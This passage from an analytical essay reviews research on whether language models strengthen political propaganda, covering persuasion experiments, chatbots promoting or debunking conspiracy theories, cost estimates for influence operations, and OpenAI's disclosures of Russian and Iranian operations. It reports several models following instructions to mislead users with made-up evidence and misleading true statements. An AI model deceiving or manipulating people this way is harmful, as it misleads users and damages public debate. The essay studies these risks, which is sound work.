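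The US effect may have been smaller because Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. A fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation, because many people probably had no settled opinion on the proposal. Among participants without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot in favor ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. This group had only 193 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

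The chatbots again persuaded people mostly with facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 points in Poland. Removing personalization made no significant difference in Poland. These results support Hackenburg's explanation in different countries and on a different kind of question, although Hause Lin and David Rand were on both teams.

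The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker here. When Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, people whose preference had changed during the conversation had kept, on average, about a third of the change. But the difference in candidate preference between everyone who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and everyone who had talked to the pro-Harris one was too small to distinguish from chance. Some effect may still have remained, because a third of 2.9 points is only about 1 point, which is hard to detect, especially after some participants had dropped out.

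Lin and colleagues had told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate were less accurate. The gap was 22.5 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, about 6 in Poland and less than 5 in Canada. The researchers then had 12 other models write opening replies to some of the American participants and found the same imbalance.

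Another AI program did the scoring, and it marked text down for what it classed as bias as well as for factual errors. This was part of why it gave 0 out of 100 both to a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's openness. But political bias in the scoring seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers showed 80 of the assessments to about 800 Democrats and Republicans, who on average agreed with each one. The cause remains unclear. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so they make more mistakes for one side even when told to be truthful.

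### Whether falsehood itself persuades

Lin's American results show no sign that the less accurate chatbot was more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot raised the share of its users who said they would vote for Trump by 1.4 points, while the more accurate pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 points. This is weak evidence on whether lies persuade better than facts, because the chatbots were arguing for different candidates.

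Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI program with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by language models, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Even telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

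Persuasion and inaccuracy might rise together for either of two reasons. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because an invented statistic can fit an argument perfectly. Or, as Rand has suggested, models pressed for more facts may run out of accurate ones. The additional claims would then increase both persuasion and inaccuracy, even if the false ones were no more convincing than the true ones.

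Several results from the study favor the by-product explanation:

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking replies with the best forecast (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
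| Telling the model to fabricate (largest Llama model) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The model told to fabricate did not become more persuasive, which is evidence against false claims having a special power to persuade. Models that imitated successful conversations became more accurate and no less persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conditions with more false claims were more persuasive.

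The fabrication test was weak, however, because the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points compared with a model instructed to use facts. If each conversation contains ten claims, that is one more inaccurate claim every four conversations. Even if lies were much more persuasive than facts, such a small increase would barely change the average persuasive effect.

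A campaign that only wanted to win an argument could still do harm by spreading a lot of misinformation without intending to lie. In the combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, a model made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or almost seven, were inaccurate. In an average condition, the model made less than one inaccurate claim per conversation.

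### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Most of the issues in Hackenburg's study were matters of opinion, where a persuader can find true facts to support either side. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether a model can make people believe something false.

The first prominent results were encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in Science, that talking to a chatbot could lastingly weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Other researchers have since used similar conversations to address doubts about vaccines and climate change. The method relies on the ability Hackenburg and colleagues identified. A believer may have a dozen pieces of evidence in mind, and a chatbot can answer each one, which a friend or a general fact-check seldom can.

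Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, repeated this experiment and also tested the opposite. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and the participants rated their belief before and after. The researchers also checked the theories and classed 91% as false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

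| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

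The models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they argued against them, except in the truth-only version. Participants rated the quality of GPT-4o's arguments higher when it was promoting a theory. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already followed the instruction to mislead in 97% of conversations.

Instructing GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, it still argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of what it was when the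 model was free to lie.

Falsehood did add something here, which seems to conflict with the fabrication test. The results may differ because of how much true material was available. Someone arguing for higher taxes can find plenty of accurate supporting facts and gains little by making up more, while someone arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out of them. On this view, lying helps most when the conclusion is false. But more lying doesn't necessarily mean more persuasion. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did with less than half the share of false claims, though the two models differ in many other ways.

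Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 tried to promote a theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where researchers told it to, and it argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this misuse, but the other leading models in these tests did not resist it.

Arguing against the theories had some advantages. With the unrestricted version of GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The damage was also reversible. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior, and was 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered this to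 10%. After being corrected, participants misled by the unrestricted model typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims they had just heard, and someone misled by a real propagandist is unlikely to get such help.

The participants were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. The researchers asked them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After conversations against the theory, the percentage willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 points. After conversations promoting it, the increases were all under 9 points, and none was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear that posting something that may be false will hurt their reputation. If so, a propagandist can't count on converts to pass the message on,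 though one who runs fake accounts doesn't need them to.

### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even under the truth-only instruction. It still made some false claims, but they don't seem to be the main reason belief rose. Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which that model promoted a theory. Among models free to lie, belief rose by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

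For example, a chatbot could try to make someone distrust a new vaccine by mentioning that governments have run unethical medical experiments, that officials concealed some of them for years, and that drug companies have paid large fines for misconduct. All of this is true, but none of it shows that the vaccine is dangerous. The chatbot leaves the reader to draw that conclusion and omits the trial results that would count against it. Psychologists call this paltering, which means deceiving people with true statements.

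Human propagandists have long worked in a similar way. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzes 214,646 fact-checked claims. A language model labeled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the labels. Manipulating information was far more common than inventing it. Fact-checkers chose which claims to investigate, so the true proportions may differ. Paltering could be even more common than the data suggest, since fact-checkers have less reason to examine accurate statements.

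Even a model that never hallucinates can therefore select facts to support a false conclusion, and someone who checks each sentence will find no errors. The truth-only instruction is still useful, because it made promoting conspiracy theories much harder. But it worked partly because the model argued against the theories when the evidence contradicted them, and a propagandist could train an open-weight model not to do that.

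### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychology students stop listening to a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. If people do stop, Marcus's argument is weaker, since unreliable models would eventually lose their credibility.

The students answered 30 difficult questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In one group the adviser argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and in another it argued for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student. The researchers wanted to know whether the adviser's earlier record would affect how many students gave in.

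An adviser's record affected how well it persuaded students if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, compared with 61% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no difference, and the figures were 90% and 89%. The students trusted the adviser at first and lost that trust only when someone showed them its mistakes.

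In these experiments, the student had felt unsure about the fifth question. A further experiment used questions that students had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. An adviser whose advice had always been bad still talked 48% of them out of the right answer when they had no feedback to expose it. Confidence gave some protection in the opening conversations of the earlier experiments, where the adviser succeeded 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

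In politics, unlike in physics puzzles, people have loyalties and prior opinions to fall back on. But politics may be worse in another respect, because a voter who hears that a candidate took a bribe may never find out whether it was true, whereas the answer to a physics problem can be checked. The students were also bad at judging why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. An occasional hallucination and a disinformation campaign could look the same to a user, and both could go unnoticed without outside correction.

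### Whether people would pay attention

The participants in these experiments were volunteers, many of whom received money or course credit. They discussed a topic that a researcher had chosen, and some designs stopped them from moving on for at least 30 seconds, whereas members of the public can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the ones people are least willing to have. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes a study that similarly found that the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to talk to political chatbots greatly limits the chatbots' impact.

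Changes in survey answers may also not carry over into behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tests this by measuring whether people signed real petitions, and reports sizable effects. This suggests that participants in persuasion studies aren't just being polite to the researchers. But the people who signed had also sat through a conversation as part of a study, so the result doesn't show whether people would pay attention to a model outside one.

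Laboratory studies may also understate the danger, for two reasons given in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). First, people in experiments talk to a chatbot they have never used before, and they might trust the one on their phone more if it is familiar and remembers earlier conversations. Second, most experiments measure one conversation, while a chatbot in daily use could repeat its message for weeks. Costello and colleagues found mixed evidence on familiarity. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but people who used it often were harder to persuade.

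The eight-week study, published in November 2026, tested repeated exposure in a field experiment. The persuasion was covert, so people had less reason to turn away from it than from a chatbot that openly campaigned, but it had little effect on their political views. This is the best available answer to the objection about attention, and it supports the skeptics. It is only one experiment, and a small effect could still matter in a close election. But if weeks of repetition made AI persuasion much more powerful, this study should have found signs of it.

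One possible reason for the difference is that covert chatbots can't use the method that works in the laboratory, which is to make many claims quickly. A chatbot that argues openly can make 25 claims in nine minutes, but users who don't want a political argument will leave. Hiding its purpose can keep those users talking, but the chatbot then can't argue at length about taxes when they have asked for a recipe.

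Propagandists who publish posts and articles don't need anyone to start a conversation, but they still need people to read what they publish. The 200-word messages in Hackenburg's study had an effect of 6 to 7 points on people who read them, but those people were taking part in a study, and a post in a crowded feed may get no more than a glance. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for people who pay attention, but much less so for the public at large. A propagandist might hope to make up for this by producing so much material that even a tiny effect per reader adds up.

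## What cheap production changes

Premise 3 of Marcus's argument is that language models make propaganda so cheap that its volume alters the outcome. Language models have made writing cheaper, but a campaign also has to pay for accounts and people's attention, and they reduce those costs much less.

Marcus based the premise of cheap production on a comparison in Scientific American. He wrote that Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month in the 2016 election, while anyone could now own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000. The first figure agrees with a US indictment of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran the best-known troll farm. According to Defense One (2018), the indictment put the project's budget at over 73 million rubles a month, or about $1.2 million. But Marcus was comparing an organization's monthly running costs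 with the one-off price of a tool that does part of its work.

### What an operation pays for

In 2018 US prosecutors charged the woman who allegedly managed the project's finances, and published some of her budgets. The Department of Justice listed payments for activists, social media advertisements, website names and proxy servers, which hide where a user is. Talking Points Memo reported that the budgets also covered rent, utilities and garbage disposal. Some of the money paid for campaigns aimed at Russians, Ukrainians and the European Union, so not all of the million dollars a month that Marcus mentions was spent on the American election.

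None of these entries shows what the agency spent on writing, but its spending on salaries gives a rough upper limit. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a press report that the agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it for cash payments, probably the salaries of its 600 employees. On those figures, replacing every employee with a language model would have cut the budget by about half.

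Musser also estimates the saving on a single short post. Russian job advertisements and news reports suggest that employees earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts in that time, which averages out at 44 cents per post. In 2023 GPT-4 could draft one for about a quarter of a cent. But most propagandists would want someone to check the drafts, and then the cost is

cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + c) / p

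where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts an employee can write in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, c is the cost of running the model once, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Suppose an employee earns $5 an hour and can write 10 posts, so that each costs 50 cents. If checking is six times faster, the employee gets through 60 drafts an hour at about 8 cents each. Adding a cent for the model and throwing away one draft in four brings the cost to about 12 cents per usable post.

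Averaged over all the wages and speeds that Musser considers plausible, the saving at this success rate is about two-thirds, or $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. The estimate is rough, partly because the checking speeds come from studies of programmers.

Marcus's figure of $500,000 was, if anything, too high. Musser estimates that a propagandist could adapt an open-weight model for about $600, and that training a more advanced model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts.

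Fake accounts were already cheap. Opening one requires a phone number that can receive a confirmation code, and vendors sell these confirmations in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The price depends on what SIM cards cost and whether buyers must show identification, so an average confirmation cost $4.93 in Japan and 26 cents in the United States. Language models can't change these prices, but they can save labor afterwards, because an account has to post and reply like a person to remain convincing. The saving could be large, since Musser notes that maintaining accounts often costs more than producing content.

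An operator must either pay platforms to show people its posts or build a following. The Russian project seems to have relied mainly on a following. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* reports that the project's proposed budget for the first half of 2018 was over $10 million, with only about $60,000 for advertising on Facebook and $6,000 for Instagram. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak before the 2016 election, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. A model could now write most of the daily posts that attract followers. But a hundred times as many posts won't attract a hundred times as many followers, because the accounts compete for the same people's time.

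### Whether anyone wants more falsehood

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that false content was never scarce. Someone who wants to read that an election was rigged can already find more articles than they could finish, usually for free. Producing more would make a difference only if many people wanted misinformation and couldn't get enough of it, and the research they cite suggests otherwise. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. These people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones.

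Figures Musser compiled from Twitter's published data support the point about supply. Accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia each seem to have posted about 17 million tweets before December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. In an update, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) described attention as the main bottleneck. They also doubted that a flood of false content would confuse many people, since most rely on a few familiar news sources.

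One objection is that demand for misinformation isn't fixed. In *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) replied to a later paper by Altay and Mercier that misinformation can worsen the social problems that make people believe it. For example, a false story about officials stealing aid might reduce readers' trust in government, which might lead them to look for more such stories. This is a good reason not to judge misinformation only by its immediate effect on readers. But language models would speed up this cycle only if they led people to see more false stories, which still depends on getting people's attention.

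Large volumes of disinformation may also persuade through repetition. People are more likely to think a claim is true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Propagandists have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could strengthen such campaigns by rewording the message each time, which avoids the identical text that can give them away. A thousand versions of a claim could then have an effect even if false claims were already plentiful, provided that the same people saw several of the versions.

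The skeptics also doubt that better-made falsehoods would matter much. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop, but they often used a real picture with a false caption because it was good enough. Simon and Altay say people judge content by its source, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user. Journalists can use AI too, and people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore calculate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raises that of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it. But a falsehood can do harm without outweighing the news as a whole, since it may only have to reach the voters in one close race. By 2025 Simon and Altay also accepted that cheap, high-quality content probably helps propagandists more than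 newsrooms, which have reputations to protect.

Simon and Altay's case is strongest on personalization, which added only 0.4 points to persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A personalized message still has to reach the right person, and a language model doesn't make that any cheaper. Campaigns don't use all the targeting they already have. Simon and Altay cite audits showing that official US campaigns in 2020 used Facebook's most precise tools mainly for very negative advertisements. But they acknowledge that models can guess someone's location and occupation from public posts, which might save a propagandist from having to buy data. The 2023 paper mentioned only in a footnote, as too speculative, that chatbots might pose as real people and befriend someone before misleading them. Two years later, Simon and Altay examined relationships between people and AI as one of six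 main concerns.

### A propaganda site before and after

DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and often replaced the source's name with their own. On 20 September they started using a language model to rewrite articles instead. They carelessly left evidence of the change in the text. One article that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others contained traces of the operators' instructions, such as a note that the article took a cynical tone toward the US government and NATO.

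Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the switch as a natural experiment, analyzing 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With the model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The researchers left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because output had dropped then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

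To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical method that divides each article among 28 topics. They then calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as the article is more evenly spread over many. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly speaking, this means that a typical article mixed more topics, not that the site as a whole covered more. But the operators had also begun to draw on a wider range of sources, including Fox News and Russian state media, whose articles the model could translate and slant as they wished. Coverage of guns, crime and international news increased, while US domestic news declined.

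The researchers then tested articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 Americans, using ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims, the older set slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, so the operators had increased their output without losing quality.

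Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time. A bigger limitation for premise 3 is that the study measured what the site published, not how many people read it. Copying articles had cost the operators very little, so the model can't have saved them much on writing. It gave them text that had the political slant they wanted and that a web search wouldn't trace to another site.

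Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look real, which gave cover to more than a dozen carefully invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress. The story that spread was one of the few invented ones among thousands of articles, which fits the skeptics' view that volume alone achieves little. But the case also counts against Simon and Altay's argument that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, because AI cheaply filled a website that passed for a newspaper.

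### What it costs to change one mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot and with video advertisements. The basic calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / persuasive effect

with the effect written as a fraction. In their experiments, chatbots and human-made videos were about equally persuasive. On lower college tuition for immigrants living in the US illegally, each raised support by about 13 points at first and about 5 points a month later. The researchers used the lasting effect of 5 points, or 0.05, for the chatbot. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their answer to a policy question, not necessarily their vote.

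They bought $199.74 of advertising on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to start a conversation. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents to run the model, for a total of $3.68. At a rate of one persuaded voter per 20 conversations, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter, or $73 if the model had been free.

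Offering people a dollar to take part reduced the cost per conversation, though 59% of those who opened the chat still said nothing. Recruiting paid participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, cost even less.

For the video advertisements, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. People pay less attention to an advertisement on YouTube than to one in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts what share of the effect would remain outside the laboratory. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces an effect of 5 points to 0.05. The last row of the table shows the result with the median instead.

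| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video, 1% of the effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video, 14% of the effect survives | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only under the most pessimistic assumption about video. Chen and colleagues also treated the chatbot more generously by assuming that its full effect would survive. If only 14% did, persuading a voter by chatbot would cost about $340 to $530. That 14% may be too low, since someone who chooses to type to a chatbot is already somewhat attentive. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific.

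Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade an estimated 5,500. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000, even if the rest of the country responded as well as the first few thousand people did.

### Where volume matters

Chen and colleagues studied conversations, but they note that flooding social media with posts might be cheaper. A language model makes the most difference to this kind of propaganda when each post is meant for a small audience. At Musser's average of 44 cents per post, a post with 10,000 readers costs less than a hundredth of a cent per reader, leaving almost nothing to save. A post with only 10 readers costs 4.4 cents per reader, nearly as much as showing someone a video advertisement, and a language model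 that saves two-thirds of that reduces it to about 1.5 cents.

Language models make it cheaper for foreign propagandists to target speakers of small languages, which used to mean paying fluent writers to reach relatively few readers. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks online threats, reports that a Russian network running its own language models targeted Moldova and Armenia ahead of their parliamentary elections. The skeptics' evidence is also weaker outside rich countries. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on research from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, and said they couldn't rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

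Local news has small audiences too, and a town may have no reporter to contradict a false story. Voters are also easier to persuade about local candidates because they know less about them. Brookings mentions the hypothesis, so far unconfirmed, that AI-made content has more impact in lower-level races. Cheap production also makes local sites easy to replace. Within months of the BBC exposing DC Weekly, several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.

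Volume could also help in the first hours after an attack or a disaster. These events can create a data void, a topic with little reliable information, which whoever publishes first can fill. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect there, but they see no reason why it would do better than authentic content. Speed is one possible reason, because a model can produce hundreds of different posts before a reporter has confirmed the basic facts. The advantage lasts only until reliable accounts appear, and a few people writing by hand might fill the same gap.

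## How influence operations have used language models

Marcus was right that propagandists would use language models. The evidence comes mainly from the companies that make the models, which have published dozens of cases since 2024. The other half of premise 4, that propagandists gained by using them, is much less clear. Most exposed operations reached few people, and the one OpenAI rates as its most far-reaching case relied mainly on human work.

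### The Breakout Scale

The number of posts an operation publishes is a poor measure of its success, since a fake account can post all day and reach nobody. OpenAI instead grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined the company, published in 2020. It has six categories, based on how far a message travels from the accounts that first posted it:

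1. The message stays on one platform, in the community where the operators posted it.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them.
3. It appears on several platforms and spreads among real users there.
4. News media outside the operation pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

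The scale is practical because investigators can apply it without knowing what anyone thinks, but it doesn't measure persuasion. A single politician's response can put an operation in Category 5 even if no voter changes their mind, while a campaign that persuaded thousands of people in one online community might stay in Category 1.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT users, one in Russia and one in Iran. The Russian group, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

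The group secretly controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Under the invented name Mia Clark, the operators hired and paid local researchers and gave them assignments. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did the research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. A language model could have written 60 articles for a few dollars, but it couldn't have met people in person, and a front is harder to recognize when it has real staff who interview real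 experts.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their achievements for an unidentified superior and to translate and edit material. Less often, they used it to write propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Several of these fakes circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. In most cases, however, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to produce campaign material.

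Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. The rating depends on a hoax in Peru. By their own account, the operators e-mailed schools in May 2026 from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for seeking independence, while many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

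According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event did take place at a school. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

The grade is defensible because OpenAI found the press stories itself rather than relying on the operators' word. But it rests on one politician's reaction to one story, and it applies to the whole operation rather than to ChatGPT's part in it. The hoax worked because schools trusted a letter from the education authority and because the operators knew which name would anger Poles. ChatGPT's main documented part was helping the operators describe the hoax to a superior afterwards. Another operation that used a language model had also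 reached politicians before Dark Clark did, when members of Congress repeated DC Weekly's story about Zelenskyy's yachts in 2023.

The operators' reports are unreliable on other points. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also claimed credit for a made-up story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had earlier linked that story to Politology, a network with roots in the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI could not tell whether Dark Clark is part of Politology or its operators claimed someone else's success to impress their bosses.

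### Bogus Bylines

OpenAI named the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines because the group invented seven journalists and offered their work to editors. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft the e-mails pitching them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that more of the articles appeared after war broke out between the two countries in 2026.

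Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. Most of the outlets were small or midsize. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but probably far fewer people read any of these articles. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. The total also includes some articles that no editor had accepted, because they ran on the American site Daily Kos in a community section where anyone can post and staff don't review posts before they appear.

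The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. The operators used the same model for both, and they did better with a modest number of articles in outlets that already had readers than with comments in bulk. This is only one case, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from premise 3.

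It also offers the best evidence here that a language model gave propagandists something they had lacked. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was a shortcut for the Russians but more valuable to the Iranians. It gave them prose that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which Linvill thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier.

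### Old methods with a new assistant

OpenAI said that both cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. It compared the Social Research Center to a Russian operation from 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI's description fits the facts better than the caption on The Straits Times's report, which described propaganda "on a mass scale". Almost 100 articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one diligent writer could manage.

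The remark calls for caution because OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing its product's contribution as small, and because it saw only what the operators did with ChatGPT. They may have used other models for other tasks. At least one Russian network has paid for more than one model. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation that found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, though the investigators did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

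### What the companies have reported since 2024

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Its first report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), covered five and found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased their audiences. None scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo said at the time, in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, that the operators were still combining AI with human work. He thought AI helped them write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, distribution.

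In later cases, operators used ChatGPT for many kinds of desk work. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation, Sneer Review, that often wrote both a post and the replies to it, so that people seemed to be discussing it. The operators had ChatGPT write critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. They also had it write a performance review detailing how they had set up the operation. Google reported in January 2025 that influence operators were using Gemini in similar ways, for research, drafting and translation.

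The table gives the grades of several of OpenAI's cases.

| Operation | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Five operations exposed in May 2024 | Writing and editing posts, comments and articles | 2 at most |
| Chinese campaign against OpenAI, June 2026 | Social media posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low 3 |
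| Bogus Bylines, comments | Comments in bulk | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
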